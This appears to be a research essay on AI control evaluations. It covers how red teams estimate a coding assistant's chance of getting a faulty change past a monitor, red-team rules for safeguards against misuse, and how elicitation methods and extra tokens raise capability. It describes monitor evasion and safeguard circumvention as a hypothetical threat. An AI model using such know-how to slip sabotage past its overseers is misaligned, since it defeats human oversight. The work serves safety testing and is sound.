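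Sometimes it may understate the gain. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the index, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released 25 days later, scores 139.7. That difference is more than five months of progress at the current rate. Because the releases were so close together, the two models probably differ more in their reasoning training than in their base training. If a developer gave similar training to an assistant already in use, one update might bring almost half a year's expected improvement. The index also covers a broad range of benchmarks, so it may not track a narrow skill such as getting a faulty change past a monitor.

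### The red team in a misuse safety case

Other kinds of evaluation also give testers deliberate advantages, and some of their rules are more detailed than any in the control literature above. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The safeguards include training the assistant to refuse, classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, and account bans. Testers try to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they spend evading the safeguards. The developer then uses these times to estimate how many novices the effort would deter.

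The basic rule is that testers should have at least the resources and information that novices will have, including the internet, other AI models and a cash budget. Several other rules go further. Testers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a novice needs answers in the order the work requires. Testers also get a score after each submission and can submit again as often as the rate limit allows. The developer hires contractors skilled at evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. It bars them from owning shares in the company, and it also runs a public competition that pays only for results.

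Clymer and colleagues describe how the developer could make one of these advantages larger or smaller. In the most realistic version, testers don't know what a correct answer looks like and are penalized for each wrong submission. In the example's version, they still don't know, but there is no penalty. In the most generous version, they get the correct answers in advance, so they can see where the assistant has gone wrong and steer it. A control evaluation could vary feedback from the monitor in much the same way.

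When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them that they would have lost the account, lets them continue and adds time to their score. A separate red team works out how much time a novice would need to get around a ban. Real bans would waste the testers' time and make the results less stable, while ignoring bans would let testers retry without penalty. Adding time makes sense for a person who can open another account. A coding assistant may be unable to return after the company switches it off, so the calculation with d is more accurate for a control evaluation.

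The developer patches the safeguards every 24 hours. A tester who found a flaw could get answers to every request before the next patch, but a novice could use only about three answers a day. In the evaluation, the developer therefore applies a patch after three successful requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first, so that testers do not get an unintended advantage that attackers would never have in practice.

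Most of these advantages make the testers better than today's novices. Clymer and colleagues rely on repeated testing to account for what attackers may learn later. The red team keeps working after release and looks for new methods where users would find them. The developer forecasts risk a month ahead because it allows itself a month to respond. In one simulation with example values, risk became unacceptable three months after the safeguards had failed completely, so a month was fast enough. But Clymer and colleagues don't measure how much each advantage adds, and they warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

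### Leg-ups for people who test banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a clearer rule about what extra help may represent. Under its TIBER-EU programme, professional testers attack the live systems of banks and other financial firms, normally once every three years. A small control team inside the firm manages the test, and the people defending the systems don't know about it.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives testers at least 12 weeks for the attack. Real attackers may prepare for months and don't have to obey the law. To make up for this, the firm can give the testers inside information, but only information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits. If the testers still get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", usually access to a system or information about a target, so they can move on to the next stage. The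 control team and a test manager from the supervising authority must both approve each leg-up and make sure it is recorded.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires testers to list, before they begin, the leg-ups they may need, who would grant each one, and by when. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) makes similar rules binding on the most important financial firms. It limits leg-ups to cases where the testers can't advance on their own and there is no reasonable alternative. As a last resort, it also allows "catch-and-release", in which testers resume the attack after the defenders detect them, in effect getting a retry without penalty.

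These rules require a firm to connect each piece of inside information to something that a real attacker has and the testers lack. A judge in a control evaluation could demand the same, and so have more to go on than a general sense of what is reasonable. But the help mostly makes up for disadvantages the testers have today, much as fine-tuning covers s, and does little to cover what attackers may invent in the three years before the next test. The ECB partly allows for this with an optional "Scenario X", in which testers can use techniques that nobody has seen yet but that they expect in the future.

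Unlike extra compute, a leg-up can let a control evaluation test a safeguard that the red team never reaches. Suppose the company adds a final check before any code goes live, but the red team never gets a faulty change past the monitor, so nobody learns whether the final check works. The company could deliberately let a faulty change through the monitor and continue the test from there. If the final check misses 20% of such changes, an assistant that found a perfect way past the monitor would have about a 20% chance of success, provided its changes were otherwise no better than the red team's. This is not an estimate of the assistant's chance of success today.

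Letting the red team past a safeguard stands in for an idea nobody has had yet. The company doesn't need to predict when someone will have that idea, and it doesn't need a model that could think of it. This works for only some of the safeguards at a time, because if the company lets the red team past all of them, the red team is certain to succeed and the company learns nothing.

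## How much better a model gets after its evaluation

The company in the running example allowed half a doubling over three months for better methods, but that number was invented. Estimating a real one requires cases where people changed how they ran or fine-tuned a model without changing its base training. Most published cases compare two such setups at about the same time. These comparisons help estimate s because they show how much the setup matters, but g(T) depends on how fast setups improve.

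### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed the methods of the time. Researchers had tested them on different benchmarks, and ten extra points on a maths test may not be worth the same as ten on a knowledge test. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more training compute would have bought the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in four steps:

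1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the method. The training should be efficient, so that C is the least compute that reaches p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the method.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the method.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

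A gain of 5 means that the method improved the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they used often lacked the data for step 3. In those cases they gave only a lower bound. For example, GPT-3.5 with an agent scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 with simple prompts on a programming test. They estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS on that test was more than 10.

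Most of the surveyed methods gained more than 5, and some gained more than 20. Any fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, though some methods made the model far more expensive to run.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: a calculator, search engine and others (Toolformer) | more than 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
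| Prompting: asking for step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Scaffold: the LATS agent | more than 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
| Choosing a solution: a checker picks the best of 100 | more than 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned data | about 5 on science and engineering, more than 67 on maths | about 10% | 1 |

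Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a gain of 5 equals about 11 months of software progress and a gain of 20 equals about 20 months, though only on the test where the gain was measured.

The gains from different methods can't simply be multiplied, because most of them are narrow. Toolformer did much better on factual questions but no better at translation, even though it had a translation tool. If one method gains 20 on arithmetic and another gains 20 on programming, using both doesn't produce a gain of 400 on anything. If the gains did multiply, four methods worth 5 each would be worth 625 times the training compute, which no red team could match.

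Some methods also overlap, so two prompts that both get a model to break a problem into steps may be worth little more together than either is alone. Other methods reinforce each other. Fine-tuning on clean data gained more than 67 on maths benchmarks, and adding a majority vote among several answers raised the gain to more than 2,000. On science and engineering benchmarks, adding the vote only raised the gain from about 5 to more than 6. Dividing the two maths figures doesn't give the vote's own contribution, because "more than 67" could mean 70 or 700.

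Lower bounds also can't show that a margin is large enough. If a developer knows only that a method gains more than 10, it can tell that a margin worth 8 is too small, but not whether a margin worth 12 is enough. Many of the figures also come from papers that introduced the method they measured, so the survey probably leaves out methods that failed.

Finally, tests of a current model already include some of these gains, because reasoning models think step by step without a special prompt. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

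### Where the measurement starts

In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, published a study of how far one model improved from different starting points. It assembled 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a faulty one, or estimating a quantity without internet access. METR ran six agents built on GPT-4, none of them developed using these tasks, and allowed each one 500,000 tokens per task. Performance had levelled off by that limit, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain the differences between the agents.

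The weakest agent used the base model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, in a simple scaffold and succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The next two agents used the same scaffold with OpenAI's first public release of GPT-4 and its June 2023 update, and the one with the update succeeded on 30%. METR then kept the model fixed and improved the scaffold. One agent used OpenAI's chat format for calling tools, and the next added tools for reasoning, editing files, browsing and reading images. The last agent proposed eight actions at every step, used a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose among them, and succeeded on 38% of the tasks.

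OpenAI's work after base training therefore added about 25 percentage points, roughly as much as METR's best agent gained when METR switched it from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Each of the two scores had an error bar of 6 points either way. If we treat the errors as independent, the true gain could be from about zero to 16 points, and a cautious developer should plan for the upper end of that range.

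Percentage points understate the contrast. The odds of success rose about eightfold between the base model and the June release, and by a factor of about 1.4 after that. A developer needs a much larger margin if it measures its model before finishing post-training than if it waits until the model is ready to deploy, because the margin has to cover the remaining post-training. The model may end up equally capable either way, so most of the difference in margin comes from when the developer measures.

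METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once somebody has competently trained it to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, and gave reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low.

These figures might be too high because METR chose tasks partly to separate agents of about this ability, which exaggerates the differences between them. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% may be too low a starting point.

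METR's estimates might be too low because OpenAI had probably put less effort into dangerous skills than into ordinary ones, leaving more easy improvements for others to make. METR also could train the weights only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Its comparison between model generations may also understate the gain from elicitation, because METR designed most of its improvements for GPT-4 and then reused them for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the older model was better than it looked, the gap between the generations was smaller than METR reported, and the gain from elicitation was a larger share of it.

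### Fixed models with newer scaffolds

METR's tentative conclusion has held up in its later tests. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no sign that these coding scaffolds, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, beat METR's general-purpose ones. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

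METR's reviewer thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might do better, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. That leaves room for one doubling, which is twice what the company in the running example set aside. The test also had no human user, but people usually check in on these scaffolds as they work.

Another null result comes from *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tests whether agents can reuse neuroscience data. A different harness had no significant effect on Claude Opus and made the GPT model worse, while better prompts and newer models raised scores significantly.

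Other comparisons show large differences. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, with a deliberately simple scaffold. With the best public scaffold, the same model scored 62.2%. The paper also forecasts that later models would reach about 54% with the simple scaffold by January 2026. By that forecast, a year of better models would not have made up for the weaker scaffold. But the best scaffolds usually use more compute and include prompts written for this benchmark, so part of the gain may not carry over to other work.

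*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions for general assistants. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffold. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points between scaffolds.

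The 28-point gap needs some discounting. It excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, and Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes. The gap is between the worst and best of three scaffolds, so a developer that tries all three and keeps the best has already closed it.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another. They used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models with several scaffolds on each benchmark. On GAIA, the benchmark that Starace used, switching to a specialised scaffold improved some models and made others worse. They recommend that anyone trying to measure a model's maximum ability run it in several scaffolds and take the best result. This variation also means that a developer can't assume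 a gain measured on someone else's model will apply to its own.

These findings are compatible if the gain depends mainly on how good the first setup was. METR had spent years on its scaffolds, and newer ones added little that it could detect. Pimpale and colleagues had deliberately kept theirs simple, and there was a lot left to gain. This is encouraging for a developer that puts real effort into its first measurement, but METR's results cover only a few models and ordinary tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much a model might improve at defeating a monitor.

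### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

An evaluation setup that works well for one purpose may still leave out something important. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules players must discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

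The two harnesses ran the same model on the same games but differed in what they let the model remember. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but that explains very little of the gap between them. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total, so the better score didn't come from using more tokens either.

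OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own measurements, retained reasoning and compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and says its models learn to work this way in training.

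So this was an elicitation gap, and closing it required no new techniques. If a developer measured its coding assistant with a generic harness and then deployed it with these settings, s could use up the whole margin on the first day. Measuring the assistant with the harness it will actually have would be much easier than providing a margin large enough to cover the mistake. It is unclear how large that margin would need to be, because 99.9% is at the ceiling of the test, and because puzzle games that reward remembering earlier moves may exaggerate the effect.

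Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had also compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% in its own coverage.

### Re-tests and public contests

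An older case comes closer to measuring improvement over time. For *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) spent some weeks improving agents for a set of high-school-level security exercises. GPT-4o solved 50% of the tasks in ten tries each with an agent design that followed the benchmark's original one, and 92% in five tries each with their improved design. They used a version of the model from August 2024 and published in December, so the work took at most about four months.

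No single change accounts for the result. Removing the planning step, allowing fewer turns or leaving out extra software each reduced the number of tasks their best agent solved by only three or four out of 85. They suspected that GPT-4o had seen some of the answers in training, which may have raised its scores, but they believed the improvement itself was real. The starting design was already more than a year old and tightly limited what the model could do, so much of the gain was probably available when GPT-4o came out.

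*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that spending less than $36 on compute could improve an agent's performance on the same benchmark by more than 40%.

A developer could also pay outsiders to look for what it has missed. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe opening two public hacking competitions to AI teams. They set the difficulty of the first so that their own earlier agent would solve about half of the 20 challenges. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four teams had spent about 500 hours on its agent, and a second had spent 17. Another of the four agents was Claude Code, off the shelf, with a prompt for this kind of challenge. The prize money came to $7,500.

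In the second competition, the best agent solved only 20 of 62 challenges, and the Claude Code agent that had solved 19 of 20 now solved only 5. Petrov and Volkov explain that their harness couldn't deal with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Anyone who stopped at that result would have badly underestimated the model.

Petrov and Volkov propose standing bounties for elicitation. To use them to set a margin, the developer would have to require every entrant to use the same model, because otherwise a team might win with a better model instead of a better method. The developer would also need to attract the right people. Petrov and Volkov invited nine security startups and none accepted, though one that they hadn't invited did enter.

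Agents may also look for improvements themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes agents that improve their own memory, tools or entire scaffold while the model's parameters stay fixed. The results so far are mixed. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents scored 42.9% with skills they had written and 45.5% without them, but it also notes that some frontier agents do benefit from what they write.

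### Freezing a model and testing it again

To estimate g(T), a developer needs to know how much earlier models improved after their evaluations. In the most useful experiment, the developer would save a copy of the model's weights on the day of an evaluation, and a competent team would measure the model's time horizon with the best methods available. After 3, 6 and 12 months, other teams would repeat the same tests on the same weights with whatever methods were available by then. Each team would get the same number of working hours and the same token budget, since the value of extra tokens is a separate question.

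A later team might do better only because the first one overlooked something. To separate the two, another team could repeat the measurement using only the methods available on the first day. Write h₀ for the first team's result, h₀′ for this second attempt with old methods, and h₃ for the result with the methods available after three months. Then, in doublings,

s ≈ log₂(h₀′ / h₀)

g(3 months) ≈ log₂(h₃ / h₀′)

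If the three results were 2, 3 and 4 hours, s would be about 0.58 and g about 0.42. The split would be imperfect because people on the team using old methods can't forget what they have learned since. They would probably do a little too well, which would make s look larger and g smaller than they are.

Several of the problems above suggest further rules. The tasks have to stay private and be hard enough that the model can't reach the maximum score within a year. No scaffold may include a stronger model, because the score would then reflect the stronger model's abilities. For example, Turtayev and colleagues reached 95% when OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the plans, and 92% when GPT-4o wrote its own. The teams should also report methods that didn't work, as the AI Security Institute already asks its researchers to do. Those researchers also see elicitation experiments as a possible way to forecast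 capabilities.

g(T) has to include fine-tuning, which strictly frozen weights would rule out, so some teams should be allowed to train a copy of the model. Changing the scaffold and the weights together may bring out more capability than changing the scaffold alone. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) compared a harness found while a model was being trained with one found for the base model before that training. When the researchers trained new copies of the base model with each harness, the copies with the first harness scored 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points higher on three coding benchmarks.

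The developer needs a distribution of gains, so it has to measure more than one model. Suppose it has measured the gains of n earlier models, and the next model's gain comes from the same distribution. The chance that the next model gains more than all of them is 1/(n + 1), so the developer needs 19 earlier models to get that chance down to 5%. It may need more if the models are from the same year, because a single new method could improve all of them at once.

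None of the studies above comes close to this. METR's 2024 study is perhaps the nearest, since its scaffolds roughly followed a year of METR's own progress and four of them were run on the same June 2023 version of GPT-4. But it covers one team and one model, and the error bars are wide. METR's later test of GPT-5, about six months after the model's release, found no improvement from a newer scaffold, though METR didn't try every method that had appeared by then. Gundlach and colleagues cover many more models but, as they acknowledge, have too little data over time to show whether scaffolds are improving. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), which studies how far coding agents can improve themselves, describes the decisive experiment as holding the weights fixed while varying the scaffold, but doesn't claim to have done it.

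A developer can get its first results without waiting a year if it has kept the weights, tasks and test records of a model it evaluated last year. It can give a team today's methods and have them repeat the evaluation now. If it also kept last year's safeguards, it could run the same model against them with the new scaffold to see how much a year of better methods had helped the model defeat them.

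## How much extra compute is worth

A company can count its red team's extra tokens towards a safety margin only if it knows how much ability each doubling of the token budget adds.

### Capability as a curve

Evaluators usually test a model at one token budget and report one score. If they test it at many budgets instead, the scores form a curve. A score is close to the best the model can do with this setup where the curve is flat, but it is only a lower bound where the curve is still rising, because some attempts that ran out of tokens would have succeeded with more.

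Suppose the coding assistant solves 35% of its test tasks with one million tokens and 40% with two million. If the company stops testing there, it doesn't know what the assistant could do with four million, which an engineer might give it a month later.

In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) observes that a score at one reasonable budget is fine if scores level off early as the budget grows, but that evaluators need a different measure if scores keep rising. It adds that a model may work differently if it knows its budget in advance. A model's score partway through a long run may therefore differ from the score it would get if it knew it had to finish by then.

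*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that success rates on AISI's cybersecurity tasks rise by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve an additional 8% or so of the tasks. An average run at the 50 million limit cost around $10, so a red team could afford many of them. But each equal gain requires twice as many extra tokens as the last. If each doubling adds four percentage points, the first four points require one extra budget of the original size, the next four require two, and the next four require four.

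Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the successful runs on any one task use a fairly narrow range of tokens. Below that range almost every run fails, and above it extra tokens barely raise the success rate. The average over many tasks is smooth because the range differs from task to task. Getting past a company's safeguards may be more like a single task than an average over many. If so, a red team that fails with two million tokens and again with four million could start to succeed at 16 million, and its earlier results would give little warning.

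### One long attempt or many short ones

A red team can spend extra tokens on one long attempt, in which the model explores and corrects its mistakes, or on many short attempts, in the hope that one succeeds. If an attack takes about ten million tokens to work out, ten attempts of one million each will probably all fail. Ten short attempts are better than one long one when the attack takes few tokens but some luck.

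*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones by dividing the same total compute budget among one, two, five or ten attempts. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, ten short attempts succeeded on 78% of tasks and one long attempt on 50%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the figures were 65% and 63%, and three of the six models did worse with ten attempts than with one. Newer models generally gained less from dividing the budget.

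These comparisons count a task as solved if any attempt got it right, so they leave out the problem of choosing the right answer. METR's note cites earlier research in which common ways of choosing an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts, unless a program could check the answers automatically.

Even long attempts seem to lose their advantage over independent sampling eventually. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to compare an agent's work at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. If someone can always pick the best of several independent samples, the best from a set ten times as large will win ten times out of eleven, a gain of 400 Elo points. Agents kept improving up to the largest budgets, but in the later part of the range they no longer gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase.

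Extra tokens provide a safety margin only if the red team uses them in the way the assistant could use the future gain they stand for. If the red team spreads ten times the tokens over ten attempts, the margin won't cover a later tenfold increase in the assistant's own budget, because the assistant could then make one attempt ten times as long as any the red team made.

### What larger budgets added on seven benchmarks

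McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran the broadest of these studies. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI results from two cyber evaluations, for a total of 12 models. Each model made five runs per task in each condition, with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than common defaults. The scaffold used compaction on long runs. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a run ended early if the model kept repeating itself.

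On the five main benchmarks, every model was tested with and without feedback. With feedback, it received a message after each submission saying whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Without feedback, it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer.

The table shows how much the average score rose from the top of the usual budget range to the largest budget tested, with both conditions combined. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the starting budgets differ so much.

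| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |
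| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose by only 1.3 points, but the token budget grew less than 1.5-fold because the usual budget was already close to the limit. Relative to the budget increase, the gain was almost as large as FrontierMath's. A company that saw only the 1.3 points might wrongly conclude that extra tokens barely help.

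McFadyen and colleagues count a model's score as having flattened if, at the end of the curve, it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models flattened on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the limit. All ten models tested on AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks were also still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had flattened, the oldest because it could get no further and the newest because it had completed most of the steps.

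A flat curve may only show the limits of the setup, since a better scaffold might make better use of the same tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and describe their results as a lower bound. The FrontierMath figures also come from only 12 problems.

### From 2 hours to 14 hours

A percentage can't be compared directly with a margin in doublings, but a time horizon can. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. With 2.5 million tokens per task it is about 2 hours, and with 50 million it is about 14. In doublings,

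budget: log₂(50 / 2.5) = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3

horizon: log₂(14 / 2) = log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8

Each doubling of the budget therefore added about 2.8/4.3, or 0.65, of a doubling in the horizon. If the company in the running example could rely on that rate, a margin of 1.75 doublings would take

2^(1.75 / 0.65) ≈ 6.5

times the assistant's token budget. That would be cheap, but there are several reasons to doubt that the rate applies to its red team.

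The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. The estimate is therefore longer than any task the models attempted, and it depends heavily on how AISI fitted the curve. The rate would be 0.54 if the true figure were 10 hours and 0.77 if it were 20 hours. The rate also differs between models. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same increase in budget, which gives a rate of 0.60.

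The rate is also an average over a twentyfold range, and early doublings of compute may extend the horizon more than later ones. The essay *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues that a model at first needs about twice the compute for a task twice as long, much as a person needs twice the time, but that past some point it needs far more. The essay's guess is that in some fields eight times the compute might then double the horizon, a rate of one third. The company's red team would need 3.4 times the assistant's tokens at a rate of 1, and 38 times at a rate of one third.

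AISI's data give some support to the first part of that argument. Across its cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, or somewhat more slowly, which implies a rate of 1 or more. This is higher than 0.65, probably because it is based on whichever agent succeeded with the fewest tokens, while the horizon requires one model to succeed 80% of the time.

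If longer tasks just take more tokens, a larger token budget helps partly by letting the model finish. That helps a red team whose attack needs hundreds of steps, but it does much less for an attack that is one small, well-disguised change, because the model already has enough tokens to write it. Extra tokens may also affect other kinds of work very differently from cyber tasks, as they did on HealthBench. In METR's test of Claude Code, four times the tokens barely changed the result.

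### Newer models gain more from the same increase

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how steeply each curve rose once a model started solving tasks. On the narrow cyber tasks, newer models had steeper curves in almost every comparison, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between slope and release date (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and weak or absent on the other three benchmarks they compared.

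The likely reason is that newer models waste fewer of their later tokens. AISI reports that models from before late 2025 often stopped improving early because they lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly over long tasks. Once that happens, extra tokens only prolong a failed attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did better mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six benchmarks.

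This can make an old compute multiple too small. Suppose last year's assistant stopped improving at four times its normal budget, so a red team with four times the tokens covered any budget an engineer might later give the assistant. This year's assistant keeps improving up to 50 times its normal budget, but the company keeps the old multiple. In the second month, an engineer raises the assistant's budget tenfold. The assistant now has 2.5 times the red team's tokens, and at a rate of 0.65 its horizon is almost twice as long as the red team's.

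A steeper curve also helps the red team if it attacks with the new model, because its extra tokens improve its attacks more. The company's safety margin becomes unreliable if it reuses a compute multiple that depended on the old model's performance levelling off, or if the red team keeps using last year's model.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found no consistent rise or fall in slopes over time. But that analysis used maths, science and other question-answering tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, where McFadyen and colleagues also saw little change in slope. In both sets of results, newer models could generally use more tokens before their performance levelled off. The steeper slopes seem to appear mainly on tasks where a model can act, see what happens and try something else.

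### Trading tokens for a stronger model

A developer with no stronger model to attack with might try to imitate one with extra tokens. Ruiloba Portilla estimated the exchange rate in a project for a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The project grouped public test results by how much compute had gone into training the models. It then compared how many tokens the best runs in each group needed to score 70% on a set of difficult science questions. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 1.4 orders of magnitude more tokens, or

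10^1.4 ≈ 25

times as many. More generally, imitating a model with k times the training compute would take about k^1.4 times the tokens. Epoch AI's estimate that better software cuts training needs sixfold a year would then make a year of software progress worth about 12 times the tokens, and three months worth about 1.9 times.

The estimate is weaker than it looks. Ruiloba Portilla gives the two token counts as 1.6 million and 111,300, which are only a factor of 14 (about 1.2 orders of magnitude) apart. With that figure, a year of software progress would take 8 times the tokens instead of 12. The comparison uses one score on one test, and the training compute of most closed models is also estimated. Ruiloba Portilla was the sole author, and the project does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

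Older work gives a similar but wider range. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, concluded that one to two orders of magnitude of extra inference compute could usually save about one order of magnitude of training compute. At those rates, matching a year of software progress could take 6 to 36 times the inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives an equivalent range, in which one order of magnitude of extra inference compute is worth half to one order of magnitude of training compute. It draws partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it adds little independent support.

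Tokens are also only a rough measure of compute, because a larger model uses more compute for each one. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the compute needed to run a model grows with the square root of its training compute. A model with ten times the training compute would use about 3.2 times as much compute per token, so 25 times the tokens from the smaller model would take only about 8 times the compute. Developers have since made models smaller for a given amount of training, so the true figure may be between 8 and 25.

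A red team can't assume that 625 times the tokens will imitate a model with 100 times the training compute, because the gains from extra tokens may level off first. Villalobos and Atkinson found that when answers were easy to check, repeated sampling could reduce the training compute needed by up to three orders of magnitude, using six orders of magnitude more inference compute. When answers were hard to check, the reduction was only about one order of magnitude. The目 smaller figure applies to a red team that can't easily tell whether an attack would get past the monitor.

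How well extra tokens substitute for a stronger model depends on the task, even for closely related models. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer service with tools. Extra tokens may therefore be a poor substitute on the hard tasks where the red team most needs a stronger model.

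### Will more tokens help against a monitor?

All of these figures come from capability tests, in which a model can usually make mistakes without penalty. If a coding assistant tries to get a faulty change past a monitor and fails, the company may switch it off before it can learn from the attempt. AISI suspects that extra compute helps less when feedback is "absent, delayed, or noisy". AISI's simulated corporate networks also have no active defenders, and it doesn't claim to know how the results would carry over to defended systems.

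The feedback experiments partly resolve this doubt. Between the usual budget and the largest one, scores on FrontierMath rose by 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. On Humanity's Last Exam, they rose by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Even on the benchmark where feedback mattered most, models got more than half of the gain without it. Feedback significantly raised the chance of eventual success on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

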